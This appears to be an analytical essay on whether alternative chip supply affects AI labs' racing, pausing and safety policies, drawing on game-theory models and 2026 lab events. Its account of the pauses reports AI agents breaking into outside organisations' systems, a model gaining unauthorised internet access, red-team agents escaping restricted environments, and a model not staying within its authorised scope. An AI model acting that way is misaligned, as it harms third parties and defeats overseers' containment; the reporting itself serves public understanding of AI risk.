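In the human experiment, the prize was worth only £2, and nobody could earn more than £5 on top of a £2 fee. Players made each decision alone and had two minutes to do it, whereas a lab's decision to skip a test may pass through a safety team, lawyers and a board. With billions of dollars at stake, managers might be more careful than the participants or much less careful, and we can't tell which from the experiment. It is most useful as evidence that ordinary people will match a rival's shortcuts even at a high risk to their own earnings, but its rates of Unsafe choices are not estimates for companies.

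The game's most serious limitation for studying chip supply is that players could catch up only by choosing Unsafe. A player one step behind a rival who chose Safe needed two Unsafe rounds to draw level. A trailing lab that gets more chips could instead train a larger model while testing it as carefully as before. If labs cut corners mainly because they have no other way to keep up, extra chips could make a trailing lab safer. But the discouragement effect suggests that extra chips could make a lab that had stopped trying less safe, by giving it a reason to race again.

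The experiment also cannot separate the effect of a rival's carelessness from the effect of its speed, because every fast move in the game was Unsafe. Participants who answered an Unsafe move with one of their own may have been copying bad behaviour or trying not to fall behind. If they were copying, a trailing lab that used new chips to speed up while keeping its safety standards would not lead its rivals to cut corners. If they were afraid of falling behind, its rivals would cut corners anyway. A further experiment could test this by giving some randomly chosen trailing players a free step and observing how their rivals respond.

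## Whether a leading lab can slow the field alone

People who want a single strong leader usually hope it will slow down and get the rest of the field to do the same, while people who fear one expect it to go fast and force its rivals to hurry. Wider chip supply would weaken a leader's power to slow the field and its power to speed it up, though not equally.

A leading lab that pauses alone can delay the field by the length of its pause or of its lead, whichever is shorter. If a lab with an eight-month lead pauses for six months, the next level of capability arrives six months later. If its lead is only three months, the same pause delays that level by three months and leaves the lab three months behind. Doubling the follower's compute can shorten the gap by about five months, enough to cut an eight-month lead to three.

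A leading lab can slow followers more if they copy it, because they have nothing new to copy while it pauses. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a study of restraint between countries, models knowledge spreading from the leading country's AI frontier to the follower's. A follower would depend less on that knowledge if it had enough chips to run its own experiments or could copy a different leader.

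Alternative chip supply also limits a leader that wants to run ahead. If its rivals can buy as many chips from another supplier, it gains no lead by buying up the new ones. But the rivals cannot hold the frontier back, because the frontier moves as fast as the fastest lab. A careful leader can therefore slow the frontier only if its rivals slow down too, even though a reckless lab can speed it up alone.

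### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out when two competing firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past progress.

The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle. It rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below it. Once the better firm's capability exceeds the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster that stays the same or grows as the gap widens. A disaster ends both firms' profits permanently. Pausing above the threshold does not end the danger at once, because the existing AI remains in use while safety catches up.

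A firm's profits grow at rate α for each unit of its own capability and shrink at rate β for each unit of its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance. The question is whether they prefer racing or pacing, where pacing means moving along the threshold together at speed *g*.

Whether a leading lab can slow the field alone depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the model's rising hazard. The example column uses *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1.

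| Effective hazard | In the example | What is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*) × (α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*) × α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing |

A racing firm gains 1 − *g* more capability per unit of time than a pacing one. If both firms race, the extra capability raises each one's profits at the rate α − β, so racing is worthwhile when the hazard is below the first cutoff. The second cutoff applies to a firm whose rival will race regardless. If that firm slows down, it loses growth at the full rate α, because its rival's capability is the same either way. A temporary slowdown is worthwhile for it only if the hazard is above the second cutoff.

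Between the cutoffs, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. The outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

In the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind always races. The leader may first race to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level at the threshold, they pace together. If safety is already far behind, the leader never stops, because by waiting it would lose too much growth and be exposed to the hazard for too long. The strategy can therefore keep firms near the threshold, but an industry that has gone far past it may not pause.

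### What a narrower gap does to the leader

A leader that paces at the threshold while its follower races loses its lead in

*G* / (1 − *g*)

units of time, where *G* is the gap. With *g* at 0.5, a lead worth six months of full-speed work lasts a year, and a lead worth one month lasts two months. If the leader stops completely, it has only the six months or the one month.

The follower's behavior after it catches up matters more than how long it takes to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the leader starts at the threshold with a small lead and the effective hazard is 0.9. If the follower starts pacing once it catches up, the leader's slowdown leads to permanent safety. If the follower keeps racing, the slowdown produces only a short safe period, and the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The firms in the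 model care only about their own profits, but a lab that cared even slightly about harm to others might accept this 1.5% loss.

A narrower gap can also favour restraint. The proof of the paper's main result shows that widening the gap never turns a racing leader into one that stops. A leader that is far ahead loses more if its rival draws level, so a smaller lead can make it more willing to wait, provided it expects the rival to pace afterwards. The fourth premise, that a weaker leader cannot slow the field, therefore holds for a lone pause but may not hold for a joint one.

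Joint pacing can also rest on a threat. Each firm keeps pacing because its rival would respond to a breakaway by racing forever, and a rival without enough chips cannot carry out that threat. The table applies the paper's formulas to two firms level with each other at the threshold, with a constant hazard of 0.9 above it and a discount rate of 3, as in the paper's example.

| What happens | Value to the firm that chooses, per unit of current profit |
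|---|---|
| Both firms pace | 0.400 |
| It breaks away and the rival races at once | 0.345 |
| It breaks away and the rival lacks the chips to speed up | 0.417 |

A leader benefits from breaking away only if its rival cannot respond. This is probably the best argument in the model for alternative chip supply, since a follower with its own source of chips can deter a reckless leader from breaking away.

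More chips may also make racing faster. If they raised full speed by half and left safety progress unchanged, both cutoffs in the example would double, to 1 and 2, and a constant hazard of 0.9 would fall into the range where only racing is stable. If safety progress also sped up by half, the cutoffs would rise only to 0.75 and 1.5, and pacing would remain possible. The model does not determine which case is more likely.

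### Models that rivals cannot see

Labs cannot respond to each other's unreleased AI models because they cannot observe them. In another version of the model, new capability becomes public, earns money and creates danger only after a fixed delay. During the delay, a firm can race without its rival knowing. With a six-month delay and *g* at 0.5, the firm builds a lead worth three months of full-speed work before the rival can react, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races.

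Firms cannot sustain pacing below the first cutoff, however short the delay, and can sustain it above the second, however long the delay. Between the two, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. With the same example numbers, the longest workable delay is about 0.61 units of time at a hazard of 0.9 and about 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. The units are arbitrary, but the longest workable delay shrinks about sevenfold when the hazard falls by a third. Firms that see only a moderate danger would need to know about each other's models almost immediately.

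Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the lab. Without such a commitment, a lab that holds back a dangerous model makes it harder for rivals to tell whether it is keeping to a slower pace. Extra chips might help a little if they let labs release models sooner. This is an inference from Fudenberg and Koh's model, and a lab could equally use the chips to develop more in secret.

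### A rival that will go ahead anyway

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the much bleaker result that a larger shared catastrophe does nothing to restrain competitors. Suppose that whoever deploys a very powerful AI first has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, which is a loss of 10 for everyone, and otherwise wins a prize of 1. Deploying first is worth 0.8 − 2 = −1.2. If the rival is about to deploy an equally risky AI, waiting is worth −2. Deploying is better by 0.8, and this would still be true if the loss were 100, because the lab faces the same 20% risk of disaster either way.

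If no rival could deploy, waiting would be worth 0 and the leading lab would wait. In this example, a second lab with enough chips causes the leading lab to deploy at a loss instead.

The two models differ mainly in what a firm can expect from its rival. Tan studies a race already under way, in which the winner takes nearly everything and the opponent accelerates by default. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can watch each other and change speed repeatedly. Labs that release a new model every few months seem closer to Fudenberg and Koh's firms, at least for now, though the last step to a decisive system, if there is one, might look more like Tan's race. Tan suggests making developers liable for unsafe deployment or having the winner share the prize. Both reduce the reward for going first without requiring anyone to trust a rival.

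### One careful lab among several

The usual view of a lone pause seems a little too pessimistic, judging by the numbers Gan puts on such a case in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In that view, which appears in *Who Can Say No?* (2026), each company can slow itself but not the others, so a lab that stops may lose its place at the frontier without making the world any safer.

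He starts from a baseline of three labs at 50% research and a 75% chance of catastrophe. He then holds one lab at 0.06%, the level that would be best for the three labs jointly, and lets the other two choose again. They slow from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. A rule holding all three labs to 0.06% would cut the risk to 6%, so one lab acting alone achieves 27% of the rule's reduction. Milder restraint achieves a similar share. If one lab cuts to 10%, its rivals slow to 46% and the risk falls to 68%, which is 30% of the reduction from a rule holding all three to 10%.

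In Gan's equations, each lab carries a third of the industry's hazard, and most of the drop from 75% to 57% comes from the restrained lab's share almost disappearing. If its rivals had stayed at 50%, the risk would still have fallen to about 61%, so their slowing down accounts for only the last four points. If the danger came only from the first lab to cross some threshold, the reduction from the lab's own restraint might vanish, because one of the others would still cross it.

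The number of rivals should make a large difference. Gan ran this test only for three labs, so the other rows in the table are rough estimates inferred from his equations.

| Labs | Rivals' research share, before and after | Risk, before and after | Share of a common rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% → 1–2% | 53% → about 15% | about 80% |
| 3 | 50% → 35% | 75% → 57% | 27% |
| 4 | 95% → 95% | 81% → about 72% | about 12% |
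| 5 | 95% → 95% | 81% → about 74% | about 9% |

If one of two labs holds back, the other has almost nobody left to beat and slows down a great deal. With four or five labs, the others still compete hard with one another and have no reason to slow, so the lab that holds back removes only its own share of the danger. A careful leader loses far more influence when the field grows from two labs to three than when it grows from three to four.

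Rivals might even speed up if one lab slowed down. Gan shows that when labs are nearly equal, rivals slow down in response to a lab's restraint only if the prize for winning is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times each lab's other business, where *N* is the number of labs. He assumes a prize three times as large as that business, which is exactly the threshold for three labs but below the threshold of eight for four. In his fixed-hazard case, where four labs each spend about 44% on research, three of them would probably increase that to about 50% if the fourth stopped.

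In Gan's test, the labs start level and each chooses one research share for the whole period, so it does not show what a lab with an established lead could do. Fudenberg and Koh include a lead but only one rival. While its lead lasts, a lab that is months ahead of several others probably has more power to slow them than any lab in Gan's test.

Slowing down also costs a lab money, even if it keeps its chips in use. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic made compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A lab with commitments that large could move its chips from research to serving customers, as the labs in Gan's model do, but its older models would then have to compete with its rivals' newer ones. In a June statement quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause if other developers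 at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

Foreign competitors limit what even a rule binding every American lab can achieve. American labs and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan treats a follower country that does not slow down as a separate source of catastrophic risk. He considers one case in which the danger ends when the first country finishes and another in which both countries continue to the end. In the second, the risk from the follower remains however careful the leader is.

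### A frontrunner, a laggard and a moratorium

Countries might still stop out of self-interest. The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant work. The frontrunner and the laggard each choose to race or pause. If a racing state wins, its AI has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A pausing state takes every precaution and can still win, but it moves more slowly. Racing adds 0.15 to a state's capability on the model's scale.

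The table gives the smallest loss from a catastrophe, as a multiple of the value of winning safely, that would make each state pause. The figures come from the formulas in the paper's appendix, for a winner-take-all race in which luck plays a small part (σ = 0.1).

| Frontrunner's lead | Frontrunner pauses if the laggard does | Frontrunner pauses even if the laggard races | Laggard pauses if the frontrunner does | Laggard pauses even if the frontrunner races |
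|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | at any cost | 1.4 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |

As the lead shrinks, the frontrunner becomes less willing to stop because a laggard that keeps racing is more likely to overtake it, while the laggard becomes more willing to stop because it has less ground to make up by cutting corners. At parity, both need an equally strong reason to stop.

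If both states think a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe win is good, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races when the lead is 0.2. At 0.1, both race. At parity, either both pause or both race, depending on whether they trust each other. So as the gap narrows, the leader first becomes unwilling to pause alone, and a mutual pause becomes possible only later. In this case, chips that brought the laggard most of the way to the leader would be worse than chips that left it far behind or brought it level.

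A mutual pause is easier to sustain when losing the race is less bad. When the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the cost at which two evenly matched states can sustain a pause drops from 1.6 to 0.8. Companies may find pausing easier than states do, since a lab that comes second can still sell its models, but they may find it harder if they count only their own losses from a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a moratorium harder to sustain, but they do not model this.

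### The case for a dispersed frontier

A lab powerful enough to slow the whole field could also use that power for other things. Forethought, a research organisation, gives an extreme example in *AGI and World Government*. If AI progress became fast enough, the first project to build AGI could decide what happened next for the world, and it might use sabotage, persuasion or force to stop others from building superintelligence. Such a project could slow its rivals without slowing down itself, which is not what people want when they hope for a careful leader. Forethought calls the scenario speculative and says its likelihood depends on the speed, scale and concentration of progress.

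Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* accepts that there would be less racing among Western projects if Western governments merged AI development into a single project (see the summary table in the LessWrong version). Forethought finds it very unclear whether a merger would be good overall, but tentatively guesses that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. Two of the uncertainties it lists matter here: whether competition on safety raises standards more than racing lowers them, and how far regulation could reduce racing among several projects. If regulation could prevent most of the racing that a merger would, there would be less reason to accept a dominant lab.

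*AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that having several projects could remove much of the worry about one project dominating. Fudenberg and Koh cite a related argument from critics of pacing, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who warn that government intervention might mainly protect the firms already in the lead.

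Customers and regulators also gain when the gap is small. If a government suspended the best lab's model after an accident, users could switch to the next best, losing a month of progress if the second lab were a month behind and a year if it were a year behind. Regulators are more likely to act when users would lose less. Customers who dislike the leader's prices or terms can also switch, and the leader knows this. So although a small gap weakens a lab's power to slow the field by its own choice, it may make it easier for others to stop that lab.

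The reply is that power can be limited in other ways. A government could confine a single project to the most expensive stage of training, ban it from selling services, and let competing companies turn its models into products. The project would have no customers to overcharge and less money for lobbying. The Forum essay treats the choice of institution to govern a dominant project as the most important question, and possibly the highest-stakes problem of constitutional design in history. Forethought leaves open how well market mechanisms and checks and balances would work inside a single project.

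Someone has to design these limits and enforce them against a lab that may be growing stronger every month, whereas a rival restrains a leader without such planning. But a rival does this only if it is independent, and Google and Amazon supply Anthropic, compete with it and own part of it. The benefit of rivals also shrinks with each extra lab. One close rival gives customers and regulators an alternative, and by rough estimates from Gan's model, it would leave a careful lab with about 80% of the effect of a common rule. A second rival adds less choice and would cut that to 27%. Concern about concentrated power is therefore a strong reason to want two frontier labs, but a much weaker reason to want five.

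## What leading labs did in 2026 with rivals close behind

The leading labs were weeks or months apart in 2026 and the top place changed hands several times, which makes the year a rough test of the race models. If those models are right, labs this close should have cut back on safety and refused to pause alone. Their written policies mostly fit that prediction, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all made some of their safety commitments depend on what rivals do. Their conduct fits less well, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each held back training or an AI model between August and October, though none of them had a long lead.

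### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Before February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 24 February, replaced that promise with narrower ones. The most important applies if Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In that case, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

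Few models would count as highly capable. The closest definition to this in the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a model that could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or one that has helped to double the pace of AI progress. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is close to the second condition. But the estimate covered only well-specified tasks, while Anthropic's definition covers AI capabilities as a whole.

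Even if a Claude model met the definition, the promise would probably not apply while the gap was this small. Anthropic led OpenAI by three points on the Intelligence Index in November, which is not clear evidence that OpenAI won't soon have a similar model. Wider chip supply would make such evidence harder to get, because a rival that seemed to have too little compute to catch up might buy chips from another seller.

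Anthropic said it made the change because the overall risk depends on all developers. If one paused while others went ahead, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the lab that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The change applies the fourth premise, that a weaker leader cannot slow the field. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen, so it was preparing for a careless rival.

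GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, reports a second justification. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous capability could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. The new policy has a similar weakness, because Anthropic decides for itself whether it has a significant lead and can avoid a delay by concluding that it does not.

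The change was smaller than it looks, though. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by one of the people who pushed for the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. The policy's July version goes slightly further, saying that the company would "strongly consider pausing" even where the policy does not require it.

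OpenAI and Google have no comparable clause about leads in their published rules, but they take rivals' safeguards into account. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels: High, for those that significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical, for those that create a new kind of threat. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one. If another developer builds or releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

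Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, says that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant organisations adopt similar ones. When Google decides whether it can release a model that people might misuse, it considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. It reasons that if similar models with few safeguards are already available, its own release probably adds little risk.

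| Lab | What a rival does | What the lab may then do | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Comes close enough to end Anthropic's significant lead | Stop delaying | Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| OpenAI | Builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Lower its safeguards for that capability | OpenAI must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
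| Google | Offers a similar public model with few safeguards | Count its own release as adding little risk | This reasoning covers misuse, not models that could speed up AI research |

Anthropic's clause depends on how close the nearest rival is, while the other two policies depend more on how many developers there are and how careless the worst of them is. If each rival independently had a 20% chance in a given year of releasing a High model with weak safeguards, the chance that at least one did so would be 36% with two rivals and 59% with four. A model several months behind the best can still reach the High level, so alternative chips could loosen the other two policies by helping a lab that never catches up.

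### Pauses and delays

The table lists what labs held back. The triggers and sources follow it.

| Lab | Held back | Length | Rivals' releases around then | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | Grok 4.6 (xAI), Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | First on Epoch's index in September |
| Anthropic, August | Some higher-risk training and external cyber tests | Several weeks | Grok 4.6, GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | First on the Intelligence Index on 1 September |
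| Meta, by mid-September | A Muse model | Unclear | Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra | Five points behind the leaders |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Claude Opus 5.5; Google announced Gemini 4 Argon | Second to Anthropic in November |
| OpenAI, October | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | A successor was out by 17 November | New flagships from Google and Anthropic | Second to Anthropic in November |

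OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a July test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the dates of the pause. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its safety framework because the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had come close to the Critical level for cyberattacks. The framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, so OpenAI was roughly following its own rules. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September and took first place on Epoch's index, so it did not lose its position, though Astra might have come out sooner without the pause.

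The September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to escape its restricted research environments. Some escaped by exploiting previously unknown software flaws, and found ways to move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI patched the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and restarted training on 1 October.

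OpenAI led Epoch's index by two points in September and had lost that lead by November, but the 11-day pause can explain very little of the change. At 16 points a year, stopping all progress for 11 days would set a lab back about half a point. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into the pause. It scored 58 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, against 53 for GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI would have lost its tie on that index even without the pause.

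Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra probably hurt OpenAI more. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. GPT-6.2 Astra was available by 17 November, so customers waited up to seven weeks longer for a better model than Astra. Between late September and mid-November, Google took the top place on the Intelligence Index and Anthropic took it back. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how GPT-6.1 Astra would have scored, so the harm to OpenAI is a guess. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, acknowledges that the company's safety requirements slow its releases.

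Anthropic reported its own pause on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a month after disclosing that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. Its policy did not require the pause, because Anthropic had no clear lead. It released Fable 5.1 the next day and went five points ahead on the Intelligence Index. Stopping some training does not delay a finished model, so a lab can pause for a few weeks without visible loss. The effect may only appear in a later model.

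Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had held back a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. Meta was behind, so its delay could not slow the frontier. But some race models predict that a follower with little to lose will take the most risks, and Meta did the opposite if Zuckerberg's explanation is complete. A company that isn't ready to launch also has a reason to describe its delay as caution.

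These pauses are weaker evidence against the race models than they first seem. In the basic model, a leader takes as much care as its lead allows, and OpenAI's September pause used only about a quarter of its six-week lead. A six-month pause with the same lead would have contradicted the model, but no lab tried one.

The incidents also threatened the labs themselves. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. A lab whose models attack other companies has to worry about lawsuits, customers and its own security, so it might stop to fix the problem even if it cared nothing about catastrophe. Race models already predict more caution when only the careless developer suffers the setback. A danger that had not yet hurt anyone would be a harder test of whether labs will stop. The closest case is the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI acted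 on internal tests.

There were only five cases in about three months, three of them at one company, so it is hard to separate the effect of close rivals from other causes. The models became much better at hacking while the gaps between labs stayed short. A lab with a long lead might have paused for longer, or it might have paused just as briefly because the repairs took 11 days. GPT-4's long lead in 2023 is not a useful comparison because GPT-4 could not break out of a test environment as the 2026 models did. Nearly all the details come from the labs, which have more reason to publicise a pause than a test they skipped.

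### Calls to slow down together

In September, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* records that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported him. With Amodei, they head four of the five labs with the most compute. Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat.

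More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed an open letter urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of frontier AI. The letter did not ask the labs to stop. The tools presumably include ways for labs and countries to check on one another.

According to ANI's report on the responses, Amodei proposed three steps: labs would let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate its pace, and countries would cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Hosting evaluators reduces a lab's lead only a little, whereas slowing down might erase it, so a lab with close rivals should be most willing to start by hosting evaluators.

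Outside evaluators could still help by telling rivals sooner when a lab resumes training. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but announced it only on 23 October (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). A rival that relied on public statements would have thought for three weeks that OpenAI was still paused. That mistake would be harmless if the rival was not waiting for OpenAI, but it would undermine an agreement in which each lab paused because the other did.

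The timing of the essay also fits the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which firms can coordinate their pace if they see enough danger and expect each other to take part. The July break-ins may have raised the labs' estimate of the danger, and each lab could see from the public endorsements what the others said they wanted. But endorsements are easy to make, and a lab that only hoped its rivals would slow down would have the same reason to make one.

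On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes four layers of control: each company is to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on how fast anyone develops AI.

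Gan therefore expects it not to slow the race. It could still reduce the danger by improving safety work, but his model predicts that labs would offset part of the improvement by shifting compute to capability research, because safer development makes racing more attractive. Suppose the audits made safety research 50% more productive. If three labs kept half their compute on capability research, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 51%. In the model, though, the labs raise that share to 78%, and the risk falls only to 59%, a third less than it otherwise would. Gan's model does not measure how well the auditors and committees would work.

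The Accord might matter more because of a promise in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic promises to match its competitors' safeguards, delaying its own models if necessary, when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong safety case. Outside audits could supply that evidence, but the Accord does not require companies to publish the results, and Chinese labs did not sign it. If Moonshot or DeepSeek built such a model and could not show that it was safe, the promise would not apply, even if all the American labs had passed their audits. Each added competitor with such a model would also have to meet the condition.

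The signatories say that turning the four layers into law may make sense over time. This would make the layers binding but still leave each lab free to choose its speed. If the labs agreed on a speed, they might break antitrust law by jointly holding back a product. Gan notes that even the regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. His model supports treating limits on research differently from agreements on prices or output, but he does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

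The labs have not visibly slowed since the signing. By mid-November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released stronger models than the ones they had that day. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work, on 5 November, according to its *Safety* page. That was five weeks after the company restarted training. OpenAI still says it is pacing its development. This could be true, since a lab can go more slowly than it otherwise would and still release a new model every few weeks, but outsiders cannot measure whether it has slowed, or by how much.

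### Chips in the labs' decisions

The labs did not cite chip access as a reason for these decisions. Anthropic justified its new policy by pointing to other developers' behaviour, and OpenAI and Meta attributed their pauses to safety and security problems. Chips may still have mattered, since the developers Anthropic pointed to are rivals partly because of the compute they have. But the companies' explanations do not support the claim that alternative chip supply caused the weaker policies of 2026.

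Compute did affect how much safety measures could delay a lab. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in compute overhead. If monitoring took a fifth of a lab's development compute, the earlier formula implies a delay of about seven weeks at fivefold annual growth. That is more than four times as long as the September pause and roughly as long as OpenAI's lead at the time. The true delay is probably shorter, because the overhead may apply only to some of the work. A second source of chips could make a close race safer by letting labs buy extra chips for monitoring instead of taking them from training.

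However, long contracts for those chips make stopping more expensive. Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google and Amazon come to about $27 billion a year if spread evenly over the contracts. For eleven days, Anthropic would owe about $0.8 billion even if it could not move the idle chips to paying customers.
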